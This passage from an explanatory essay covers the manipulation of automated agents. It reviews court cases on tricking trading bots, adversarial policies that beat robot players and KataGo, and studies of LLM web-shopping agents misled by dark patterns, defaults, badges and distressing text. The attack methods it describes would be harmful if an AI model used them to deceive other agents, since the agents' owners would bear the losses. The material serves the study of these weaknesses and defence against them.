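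Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy and money laundering offences. The trial ended in a mistrial on 7 November 2025, after three days of deliberation. Jurors could not agree that the brothers had wilfully made a fraudulent misrepresentation, according to Yona's *Jury Deadlocked on Alleged Cryptocurrency Heist by MIT-Educated Brothers*. Prosecutors asked for a new trial to begin as soon as February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). The brothers asked the judge, Jessica Clarke, to acquit them instead, and she did so on 16 November 2026.

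Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, roughly a falsehood that could affect what the recipient does. Chowdhary quotes Clarke's finding that the zeros in the summary "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read those fields. The bait was the other possible falsehood, but Clarke found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions either, according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. She noted that the brothers had not made the transactions on a regulated market whose rules prohibited such conduct. She stressed that she was not deciding whether they had acted morally or committed some other crime.

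There will be no retrial. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury deadlocks, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because his jury had reached a verdict, which a higher court could restore.

### Did anyone argue that a program cannot be deceived?

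None of these courts acquitted anyone on the ground that programs have no minds. Eisenberg's lawyers came closest to making that argument. They described Mango Markets as "permissionless and automatic", and said that nothing he represented to it could have influenced its decision to lend. That is true of any implied promise that his collateral was sound, because the software had no way to take a promise into account, but the software did use the price of MNGO to calculate how much to lend. The judge did not need to decide whether the relevant representation was the promise or the price, because he found nothing false in what Eisenberg had conveyed.

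The Peraire-Buenos' lawyers made a similar argument about the deceiver. Prosecutors told the jury that the brothers had posed as an honest validator. According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, an opinion piece on the mistrial, the defence called this nonsensical because a validator is only code, and code cannot pose as anything. This argument is weak, since a person can deceive someone through a machine, as a forger does with a printer. The defence's written motion relied on a better argument, that no false statement had altered or could have altered the bots' trades. In arguing this, the defence seems to accept that a false statement could in principle alter what a bot does.

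In Norway, the prosecution framed the charge in a way that avoided the question. Kjøde (2010), in *Robotsaken*, a presentation given after the first trial, quotes the district court as observing that the men were accused of misleading the market, not Timber Hill. Yet the court also wrote that they knew they were trading with a machine, set out to mislead Timber Hill and succeeded. It described an automated trader as misled without treating this as a problem, though "Timber Hill" could mean the firm or its program. In *Coscia*, the Seventh Circuit likewise upheld a fraud conviction without establishing whether people or programs had read the decoy orders.

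Clarke's reason for finding the zeros immaterial is close to the test in the *Renault* case, which asks whether correct information would have changed what the program did. Applied to the software in the four cases, that test gives different answers:

| Program | What set it off | Would correct information have changed what it did? |
|---|---|---|
| Timber Hill's pricing program | Small purchases | No, it repriced after every trade |
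| Programs trading against Coscia | Large orders that he meant to cancel | Probably, if they used the orders to judge demand |
| Mango's lending software | The inflated price of MNGO | Only if the correction came as a lower price |
| The relay | A signed summary | No, it did not read the false fields |
| The sandwich bots | Bait purchases | Probably, since the trade paid only if the bait stayed in place |

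Timber Hill's program is the least plausible victim of manipulation. It had no input for why someone was buying, so even an announcement that the buyer planned to sell everything back within minutes would not have changed its response. The rule "raise both prices after a sale" describes the program as briefly as saying that it took each purchase as a sign of demand. Its programmers may have believed that purchases indicate demand without building that belief into the program.

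The sandwich bots are better candidates. According to DL News, the bots' owners testified that they would not have let the programs trade if they had known what would happen next. That shows only what the owners would have done, but a bot that could foresee the switch would have had no reason to buy either. The bait therefore seems to have misled the bots, although it alone could not have cost them the $25 million. If the relay had kept the block hidden, the bots would have sandwiched the bait and made a profit. The brothers needed both to mislead the bots and to exploit the relay.

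The legal results don't follow these distinctions. The argument that the programs trading against Coscia formed false beliefs is about as strong as the same argument for the bots that lost money to the Peraire-Bueno brothers, but Coscia went to prison and the brothers went free.

### Looking through the program to its owner

In all four cases, prosecutors treated people or firms as bearing the loss, which is consistent with the owner-representative view. The courts disagreed more about whose knowledge and expectations mattered.

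In *Peraire-Bueno*, the prosecution named the bots' operators as the victims and used their testimony to show that they had not agreed to what happened. The defence wanted the court to consider only the software. Its motion emphasised that the alleged victims were automated programs, that they had lost their money in trades they were programmed to make, and that they had never dealt with the brothers directly or indirectly. Clarke asked what the program that received the false fields did with them. The Singapore Court of Appeal instead decided *Quoine* by asking what a programmer knew.

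One advantage of Clarke's approach is that a court can run or inspect the software, whereas an owner's account of what she expected will usually favour her. But the approach can overlook what people relied on. The owners of the bots presumably chose this system because they trusted it to keep their trades hidden until a validator had committed to them. According to DL News, prosecutors pointed to the software's specifications, which described it as designed to prevent validators from modifying blocks. The brothers' lawyer replied that there were no terms of service, and that the financial penalty for submitting an invalid signature was a disincentive rather than a rule. Chowdhary quotes Clarke as accepting that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of the system, but Clarke did not consider that enough for fraud.

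The Norwegian judges also considered the owner, but mainly to decide how much protection the owner deserved. Webster thought that a firm might sensibly choose a cheap program and accept that other traders would sometimes profit from its weaknesses, because fixing them could cost more than the losses. On this view, Timber Hill's losses were partly a cost of doing business. The argument has some force, though the judges did not say that Timber Hill had made such a calculation.

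Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, drew the opposite conclusion from the same separation between program and owner. A person who traded as the program did would soon notice that he kept losing money, but the program could not, and nobody at Timber Hill corrected it for months. Tønder argued that the defendants had therefore done more than beat a bad trader, because they had repeatedly used a program that could not learn from its losses to create false prices.

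Owners often intervene once they find out. Larsen told the *Financial Times* that the bank UBS once forgot to set a lower limit on one of its algorithms and sold him some cheap shares. The bank called and asked him to reverse the trade, and he refused.

### Skill or fraud?

Traders have always tried to predict each other, and none of these courts treated prediction alone as a crime. According to Information Age, Larsen said that he had not set out to "trick the robot" and that anyone who traded against it a few times would see how it behaved. But he and Veiby didn't just predict the program's next price; they bought shares to cause it. By contrast, a seller who noticed that Ana's agent always raised its offer after an hour could wait an hour before replying, without sending any misleading signal.

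The three judges who acquitted Larsen and Veiby treated their trading as close to skill. The judges gave weight to expert evidence that the market generally accepted the method. The traders had given no false information, and anyone could see their purchases. The two were also small players who usually left some shares unbought at the lower price. The experts thought this would keep other traders from concluding the shares had become more valuable. Timber Hill eventually corrected its program, which made the market more efficient. Above all, Webster was reluctant to make it a crime for ordinary investors to adapt to software that large firms had chosen to use.

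Doing something in the open is a weak defence when the only party reacting to it can't understand it, and Webster herself acknowledged that it would take a trained eye to recognise the pattern. The claim that the traders improved the market would also excuse a burglar for showing people which locks are weak. Tønder objected that the traders could have reported the flaw to the regulator, but instead exploited it until the authorities caught them. The limited harm to other traders is a better defence, although Tønder noted that one bank had repeatedly complained to the exchange, and that price swings in one of the shares had affected its derivatives.

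The acquittals did not make it legal to manipulate automated traders. Knudsen (2012), the prosecutor in the case, asked in his presentation *Robotsaken* whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party was a robot. He pointed out that all five judges had found that the market was manipulated, that the majority had doubts about acquitting, and that later cases would depend on their own facts.

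Unlike Coscia, who placed large orders that he was trying not to fill, the Norwegian traders were willing to complete every trade they offered. They paid for their shares and would have lost money if the program had stopped responding. Whether a trader is willing to complete the trades he offers is a reasonable test for manipulation, but it doesn't cover every kind. Eisenberg also paid for the tokens he bought on other platforms, and the judge still found that he had manipulated their price.

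The line also does not explain why Coscia and the Peraire-Buenos fared so differently. A bait transaction is much like a spoof order, since both are offers that someone shows to a program and intends to remove before they take effect. Coscia placed his spoof orders on regulated futures exchanges, where a statute made spoofing a crime, while the brothers used bait transactions on a network that Clarke described as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Their lawyers argued that no law or rule had given the brothers fair notice that their conduct was a crime, and deliberately did not argue that whatever the code allows is legal.

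This distinction makes sense in criminal law, because people should be able to find out what is illegal before they do it. It is less clear that it should affect whether the brothers manipulated the bots. A poker player who bluffs tries to give her opponents a false belief, but most people don't think she wrongs them, because everyone at the table has agreed to play a game that includes bluffing. If the bots' owners had knowingly entered a similar game, they would have little to complain about, especially as their own programs made money by getting ahead of other people's purchases. But a successful bluff still works by misleading someone, even if the rules entitle the player to do it.

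## Why a narrow agent may be easier to manipulate than a person

Timber Hill's program lost money to the same pattern of trades for months, although Judge Tønder thought a human trader would soon have noticed it. Other narrow agents share some of the features that made the program vulnerable. Some of these features affect how an agent weighs evidence, and others make it easy for a manipulator to practise a trick and repeat it.

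### Few inputs and little background knowledge

Ana's agent had only the seller's test report to go on, which raised the odds that the laptop was sound from 1:1 to 9:1. If Ana had gone to see the laptop herself, she might also have noticed that the fan was noisy and that the seller refused returns. Suppose these two signs are independent and each is three times as likely when a laptop is faulty. The odds would then fall to 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, a 50% chance that the laptop is sound, and Ana would decline to pay $480. To mislead her, the seller would have had to fix the fan and accept returns as well as select the test result.

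A person can also notice problems that nobody told her to look for. If the report were dated before the manufacturer released that laptop, Ana would suspect a forgery. Her agent reads only the result, so it would miss this. Its developer could add a check on dates, but that check wouldn't catch a forgery with a different error, such as a misspelled manufacturer's name.

### No concept of a deceiver

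Ana could ask herself why the seller had sent only one result. Her agent can't, because it represents laptops and prices but not sellers who might want it to believe something. *The Deception Theorem* (2008), an informal blog post, argues that such an agent can be deceived but can never know it. The argument concerns "first-order" agents, whose behaviour observers can explain by beliefs and wants but which take no account of anyone else's beliefs and wants. An ant dragging food to its nest is an example. On the post's definition, X deceives Y if:

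- Y does not yet believe some proposition φ;
- X wants Y to come to believe φ, even though φ is false; and
- X carries out a plan that leads Y to believe φ.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. To know that X has deceived it, Y must believe that X wanted it to believe something false.
2. That is a belief about what X wants.
3. A first-order agent has no beliefs about what others want.
4. Therefore, a first-order agent can never know that anyone has deceived it.

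Only the deceiver needs to understand other minds. Someone who puts watered-down jam in a jar with a small hole in the lid relies on wasps to take the smell as a sign of food they can safely reach. The wasps fly in, can't get out and drown without forming any idea of the person who set the trap.

The post acknowledges that readers may find the result trivial, and it does follow almost directly from the definitions. It also rules out less than it seems to, because a first-order agent can still discover that a belief was false and learn to trust that kind of evidence less. But it has to learn this from its losses, which can be large.

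Suppose Ana's agent keeps records, and bases its 90% estimate on 100 earlier laptops with a reported pass, 90 of which were sound. It will stop paying $480 when the share of sound laptops in its records falls below 70%. If dishonest sellers now send it only faulty laptops, it will buy 29 before it stops, losing $280 on each, or about $8,100 in total. If 61% of their laptops are sound, the average loss is only $38, but the agent buys about 210 before it stops and again loses about $8,000. With 1,000 earlier laptops in its records instead of 100, it would lose about $80,000, because a longer record of honest sales makes it slower to react to dishonest sellers.

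Ana might have avoided the whole loss by asking the seller one question. Her agent's developer could also have prevented it by working out how sellers are likely to behave and setting the estimate to 61% from the start. That would protect the agent against this trick even if it had no concept of a seller.

### Practice, copies and speed

Ana will probably stop dealing with a seller after his second or third attempt to trick her. Many narrow agents don't remember failed attempts, so a seller can keep trying. Suppose an agent accepts any price up to a fixed limit between $200 and $600. A seller can find the limit to within a dollar in nine offers by always offering the midpoint of the remaining range. If he can get his own copy of the agent, he can do this without contacting Ana's.

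Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, explain mathematically why a fixed opponent is convenient to practise against. In a two-player game, the next state depends on the current state *s*, the attacker's action *a*_α and the victim's action *a*_ν, according to some rule *T*(*s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν). If the victim always follows the same policy π_ν, the attacker can treat the victim's actions as part of its surroundings:

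*T*_α(*s*, *a*_α) = *T*(*s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν), where π_ν determines *a*_ν.

The game has become a one-player problem, which ordinary reinforcement learning can tackle. The researchers add that engineers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. This precaution is sensible, but it also gives attackers a fixed target.

Searching for tricks is also more worthwhile when an agent has many copies. A seller who spends $2,000 finding a trick worth $280 a sale loses money if he can use it on only one buyer, but if he can sell to 10,000 copies of the same agent, he makes a profit from the eighth sale. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, and lists correlated failures among the risks. A trick may also work on agents that aren't copies.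 *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) reports that inputs designed to disrupt one game-playing program also disrupted others that had learned the same game.

An agent's speed can increase the damage from a trick. If a program makes 100 trades a minute, a trick that costs its owner $1 a trade will cost her $6,000 if she takes an hour to notice. A person buying a laptop can wait a day or ask a friend. But speed doesn't make an agent easier to mislead, except where a slower pace would have let its owner catch the mistake.

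### An opponent that never stands up

The best evidence that narrow agents are exposed in these ways comes from games. An adversarial policy is a way of playing that someone finds by searching for moves that make one particular opponent system fail. Gleave and colleagues looked for such policies in simulated sports between humanoid robots. In one sport, a runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. Training an adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores and used less than 3% as many time steps as training the victims.

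Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of the time, so the runner wasn't simply confused by an unfamiliar opponent. To find the cause of the falls, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value. This blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time.

The researchers also retrained the runner against the adversary, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new adversary that beat the retrained runner by physically tripping it. The retraining may therefore have removed the original weakness and left a more ordinary one.

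These robots were not especially good at their sports, so it was possible that more capable systems would be safe.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches through possible continuations before choosing a move.

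In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against the Go program KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in areas that KataGo dominated. KataGo passed as if the game were over, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, it got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

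The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule against passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all of its 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary against the protected program, and it found a different weakness. It induced KataGo to build a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, then captured the whole group. This also worked against the original program, even when KataGo searched for much longer:

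| Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move. Examining 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on an expensive home computer. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

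The adversary was a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from its games and used it without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

Pelrine's wins suggest that the attack is more than a freak sequence of moves that only a computer could find. They also illustrate the danger of letting attackers practise on a copy of a program. The adversary needed free access to KataGo's network, but people who had learned its method later beat several other Go programs. Without retraining, the adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two of the programs that people beat.

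### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. Later versions of KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against a version from May 2023.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied three defences. One was Wu's, which by then had been running for longer and used more positions. Another put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type was the cause of the problem. Attackers that had trained against each defended program achieved these results when it examined 65,536 positions a move:

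| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used some version of the ring. Human players consider the versions only slightly different and can easily defend against all of them, but what the programs learned about one version didn't carry over well to the next. The researchers suspect that self-play caused this, because training only against itself gives a program little incentive to explore strategies it would never use.

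The defences did help. A separate attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions a move, but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attacker also took little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side.

The newest network in these tests is from May 2024. In a more recent match, in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. He seems to have won by orthodox play. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, describes how he chose a long opening sequence in the second game that used up much of the board, then protected his lead. Shin needed the two-stone head start to win this way,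 whereas Pelrine had beaten an older version of the program after giving it nine stones.

A month later another leading player, Ke Jie, said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described making messy moves that the program passively follows until it is worn down. This suggests that professionals still think the weakness is real, but a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a test of a current network.

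### Manipulation, or just a weakness?

Ke also said the program is taken in by its opponent's apparent innocence, which makes it sound like the victim of a confidence trick. A sceptic might reply these attackers only found a weakness, like a tennis player who keeps hitting to an opponent's bad backhand.

The robot runner fell over even though it had accurate information about the blocker's position, and it did better when the researchers took that information away. Correct information would not have helped it, so by the test from the laptop example, the blocker was using an exploit rather than misleading the runner.

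The attack on KataGo's ring is a better candidate for manipulation. KataGo chooses moves using an explicit estimate of its chance of winning, and the adversary steered it into positions where that estimate was badly wrong. When KataGo searched further, its estimates of the decisive positions were more accurate and it lost less often. It would presumably have defended the ring if it had evaluated the ring correctly in time.

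The ring attack seems to count as manipulation, even though the adversary hid nothing. Both players could see the whole board, but KataGo misjudged what the stones meant, and the adversary's strategy depended on that mistake. A manipulator can use facts in plain view, as the man did when he told his friend about real plane crashes. Many traps that people set for each other in board games also seem to count as manipulation although, as with a bluff in poker, that doesn't mean anyone did wrong.

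Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that is hard to describe as misleading KataGo. A version of the program from December 2023 repeatedly gave its opponent two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from capturing a stone in return. Giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even if the rule had not applied, so no sensible belief about the rule explains the move. A malfunction is the better explanation. When KataGo examined 512 positions per move, the attacker won 91% of games by causing this malfunction.

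High win rates against narrow agents are therefore good evidence that opponents can make them fail, but weaker evidence that opponents can manipulate them. The difference may not matter to an owner who has lost money, but it matters more to a developer, because better information might correct a misled agent but probably won't fix one that malfunctions.

### Why a narrow agent may be harder to manipulate

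Much of what works on people has no effect on a narrow agent. Ana might pay too much for a laptop because the seller flatters her taste, because she feels ashamed of haggling, or because she has already looked at six and wants to go home. Her agent has no input for compliments, and the number of laptops it has already looked at doesn't change how it values the next one.

Shin's match shows how much this can matter even to an expert. After the second game, he said the pressure had grown midway through and he had thought he was going to lose. 羊城晚报 explains that when a Go program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents tend to assume it has already worked out the consequences, which affects their confidence and choice of strategy. Shin's reputation can't intimidate KataGo, because the program has no information about who he is.

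Developers can also patch an agent, so identical copies help whoever acts first, the manipulator or the developer. If the developer of Ana's agent learns that sellers are hiding failed tests and lowers the estimate after a reported pass to 61%, every copy can stop paying $480 the same day. A public warning about the same trick would reach only some human buyers, and some of those would forget it.

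A patch is more likely to last if the developer can state exactly what the agent must not do. The rule against early passing stopped the passing trick completely. Nobody found an equally precise rule for rings, so Wu had to train KataGo on examples. Attackers then found rings that the examples didn't cover.

Finally, a manipulator has fewer ways to influence an agent with fewer beliefs. Spoofing has no effect on trading programs that ignore the order book, and the blinded runner was almost immune to the blocker on the ground. Gleave and colleagues also found that adversaries did much worse in sumo wrestling between four-legged robots than between humanoid ones. They attribute this to the victim's inputs, which describe a four-legged opponent's position with 15 numbers and a humanoid's with 24. A four-legged robot is presumably also harder to knock over, so the comparison is only suggestive.

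In theory, more information should never hurt, because an ideal reasoner could always disregard it. Real agents don't know which information to disregard, so their designers sometimes have to decide for them. This has a cost. The ordinary blocker beat the blinded runner 78% of the time, compared with 47% for the runner that could see. If a fraction *q* of blockers are adversarial and the rest are ordinary, the two runners lose equally often when

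0.47(1 − *q*) + 0.86*q* = 0.78(1 − *q*) + 0.01*q*,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.27. Blinding the runner is worthwhile only if more than about 27% of its opponents are adversarial, and only if they don't find a new trick that works on a blind runner.

### When each side is right

An agent with few inputs can be easier or harder to manipulate, depending on who controls those inputs. If Ana's agent relies on one report from the seller, the seller only has to falsify that report. If the report comes from a repair shop Ana chose, the seller may have no way to influence the agent. Ana might then be the easier target, because a charming seller could talk her out of having the laptop tested. Adding more inputs from the seller would do little to protect the agent and could give him more to falsify.

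It also matters whether the manipulator can practise. Attackers can work for months on a frozen agent that anyone can download, as they could with KataGo, before they meet it in a real transaction. They get far fewer attempts against an agent that sellers can't copy and that stops dealing with anyone who makes a suspicious series of offers. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, which is to update the program while attackers are still learning to beat it. But an agent that learns from its opponents can also learn the wrong things from them.

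A person's advantage is greatest when the trick is new and leaves a sign that someone with general knowledge would notice, such as an impossible date or a seller who is oddly reluctant to answer questions. The advantage is smaller when the evidence looks normal. If a seller sends one genuine pass and nothing else seems wrong, a trusting human buyer may do no better than Ana's agent. A developer who has thought about dishonest sellers can make the agent do better than that buyer.

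## Language-model agents and people facing the same sales tricks

Two research teams have tested language-model agents and people on the same sales tricks, and most of the agents did worse. This suggests that a lack of background knowledge is not the main reason agents are easy to manipulate, because a language-model agent has much of the general knowledge that Ana's narrow agent lacks. It can notice that a test report is older than the laptop it describes, and its training text includes plenty about dishonest sellers.

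### Manipulative web pages

Dark patterns are features of a website that trick or pressure visitors into doing something they didn't intend. According to *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the site's owner or an advertiser may put them there. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested how dark patterns affect language-model agents that operate a web browser. The researchers generated 600 tasks on websites they had built and took 100 more from saved copies of real sites. In a typical task, the agent had to buy a bouquet for under $30 on a page where expensive shipping was already ticked. The agent could always avoid the trap and still finish the task.

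Six agents attempted each task ten times. The researchers also recruited 200 people with experience using the web, who did not know that the pages contained traps. Together, these people completed 600 of the generated tasks and 1,000 of the real-site tasks. The table shows the share of attempts on the generated sites in which the trap worked.

| Type of trap | People | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (adding costs or products quietly) | 55% | 50–86% |
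| Urgency (false deadlines or shortages) | 23% | 50–88% |
| Misdirection (confusing wording or layout) | 23% | 47–66% |
| Social proof (doubtful reviews or claims of popularity) | 18% | 60–94% |
| Obstruction (making the better choice laborious) | 44% | 86–100% |
| Forced action (demanding an unnecessary step) | 34% | 46–72% |
| All types | 31% | 60–79% |

On the copies of real sites, the traps worked on people 33% of the time and on agents 55% to 71% of the time. This gap was not simply due to agents being bad at using websites, because when the researchers removed the traps from the generated sites, every agent completed nearly 99% or more of the tasks and none made the unwanted choices. On sneaking, people did slightly worse than the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3.

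Cuvin and colleagues found three common failures in the agents' written reasoning. Some agents never mentioned an item that the site had added to the basket. Others trusted the page's claims, such as one that compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90 and chose the one marked down from $1,669.99 because it seemed better value. Others recognised the trick and still got the answer wrong. One agent was asked whether it opposed "not allowing" a site to share personal data. It identified the double negative as deceptive and worked out that opposing it meant allowing the sharing, but then chose "yes" to prevent the sharing.

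The researchers also report that more capable models were more susceptible. In the Qwen-2.5-VL family, the traps worked on the smallest model in 38.5% of attempts and on the largest in 73.7%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2% as they raised its reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens. But the smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of the tasks, and in about half of its attempts it neither finished nor set off the trap. The largest completed 38.6%, so part of the increase is probably due to agents getting far enough to encounter the trap.

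Longer reasoning can also cause harm. In one task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it was gone forever. With 256 tokens, Gemini dismissed this as "classic marketing" and later bought a different air fryer. With 16,384 tokens, it also closed the pop-up, but afterwards reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product" and bought Air Fryer B.

When the researchers added definitions and examples of dark patterns to the agents' instructions, the traps worked about 12% less often on average. Having a second language model inspect each page and point out suspicious elements reduced the traps' success rate by about 29%. The inspection worked well against false urgency, which is easy to see, but poorly against misleading wording.

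### Defaults, suggestions and cheap information

A default or a recommendation can influence a choice without containing anything false. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) tested 14 models on a game other researchers had used to study people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The player is told how many points each type of prize is worth, but not how many prizes of each type are in each basket, and usually loses two points for each of these numbers they reveal.

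Suppose prize A is worth 3 points and prize B is worth 27 (the figures are invented):

| | Number of A | Number of B | Total prizes | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket 1 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 24 + 54 = 78 |
| Basket 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 + 162 = 171 |

A sensible player spends four points to see both numbers for B, chooses basket 2 and ends up with 167. Some rounds had a default, which was always the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. In this example, that would be basket 1. Across all rounds, people chose the basket with the most prizes 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose the default every time.

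The default was usually a good basket. People averaged 161 points without a default and 175 with one, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. A player that accepted every default without looking therefore did at least as well as the average person, so doing this isn't proof of poor judgement in this game.

Suggestions are a better test, because the game suggested a basket at random. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the game also revealed the highest number in the suggested basket for free. Much like Ana's seller, who sent the one test that the laptop passed, the game showed a true number selected for being favourable. People accepted 35% of suggestions made before they had chosen and 25% of those made afterwards. Eight of the 14 models accepted significantly more of the early suggestions than people did, and many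 models accepted between 42% and 77% of the late ones. A few models accepted fewer suggestions than people did, including o3 Mini, which accepted only 7% of the late ones.

In a third test, the game made it cheaper to look at one type of prize, chosen at random. When that prize was not the most valuable, people still looked at it first 57% of the time, while eight models did so between 83% and 100% of the time.

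The strongest reasoning models did much better. On all three tests, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people. GPT-5's result depended on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. At its lowest setting, it accepted 99% of defaults and 64% of early suggestions. In the default test, the next setting up cost nearly 30 times as much to run, and the one after that over 100 times as much, so an owner who chooses the cheapest setting may get an agent that is much easier to steer.

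Nobody was trying to profit from the players in this game, so it measures susceptibility, not manipulation. In *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, an interview with Dolan (2026), Cherep makes the related point that developers may be able to detect and remove deliberate attacks, but every shop has to present its products in some order and with some default. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), another experiment by Cherep's team, varied prices, ratings and nudges in a realistic online shop and found that agents' choices also shifted substantially.

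### Position, badges and ratings

Other researchers have tested agents without a human group, which gives a more detailed picture of what moves them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page with eight products in two rows of four and asked them to buy one for a typical person. They shuffled the products between trials and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the chance of choosing product *j* is

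exp(*U*_j) / [exp(*U*₁) + … + exp(*U*₈)],

where *U* adds up the effects of a product's position, badges, price, rating and reviews, along with its general appeal. An "Overall Pick" badge, for example, added 1.06 to *U* for Claude Sonnet 4. That multiplies the odds of choosing the product by about 2.9, so a product that the agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time rises to 24%.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
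|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite position in the top row | Second | First | Third |
| Chance of choosing that position if all eight products are identical | 27% | 37% | 20% |
| Chance of buying a 10% product with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Same product with a "Sponsored" label instead | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Same product with a rating 0.1 higher instead | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price rise that an "Overall Pick" badge would offset | 92% | 65% | 138% |

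(The second row follows from the researchers' estimates. Without any position effect, every figure in it would be 12.5%.)

The last row shows what these effects could cost an owner. A seller whose $50 lamp got the badge could charge $96 and still sell as many lamps to agents using Claude Sonnet 4. Some other mistakes cost less. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to choose it 25% of the time, but on a $480 laptop that mistake costs $4.80.

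Labels warning that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to buy. In *DECEPTICON*, by contrast, false urgency worked on most agents at least half the time. A small label among eight products is easier to ignore than a pop-up that interrupts the task.

Allouah and colleagues point out that people also favour products that have badges or appear near the top of a page, and that the agents were roughly as sensitive to price as shoppers. But the agents differed so much from each other that most of them can't closely match people.

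A shop can also exploit the effort of finding information. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The agents were less likely to find the lowest price per unit when their instructions were vague and the researchers charged them for inspecting product details. A shop could similarly discourage agents from checking product details by putting them several clicks away.

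### Groceries after a distressing story

Ana's agent has no input for stories about car crashes, but a language-model agent may read all sorts of text before it shops. Ziv Ben-Zion, a clinical neuroscientist, and three colleagues studied the effect of distressing stories in *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making*. Agents using ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought groceries from a simulated Walmart catalogue with a budget of $27, $54 or $108. According to SmarterArticles' *One Sad Paragraph* (2026), each agent first read one of five accounts of a traumatic event, such as a road accident or an ambush. The researchers ran every combination of model, budget and story 50 times, for a total of 2,250 runs, and added 450 runs with neutral text.

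Each basket received a healthiness score from 0 to 1, which the agents weren't told about. The average score fell by 0.105 after a distressing story, compared with about 0.007 after neutral text. All three models bought less healthy food. The average effect was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 2.02 standard deviations, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 1.56 and ChatGPT-5 at 1.34.

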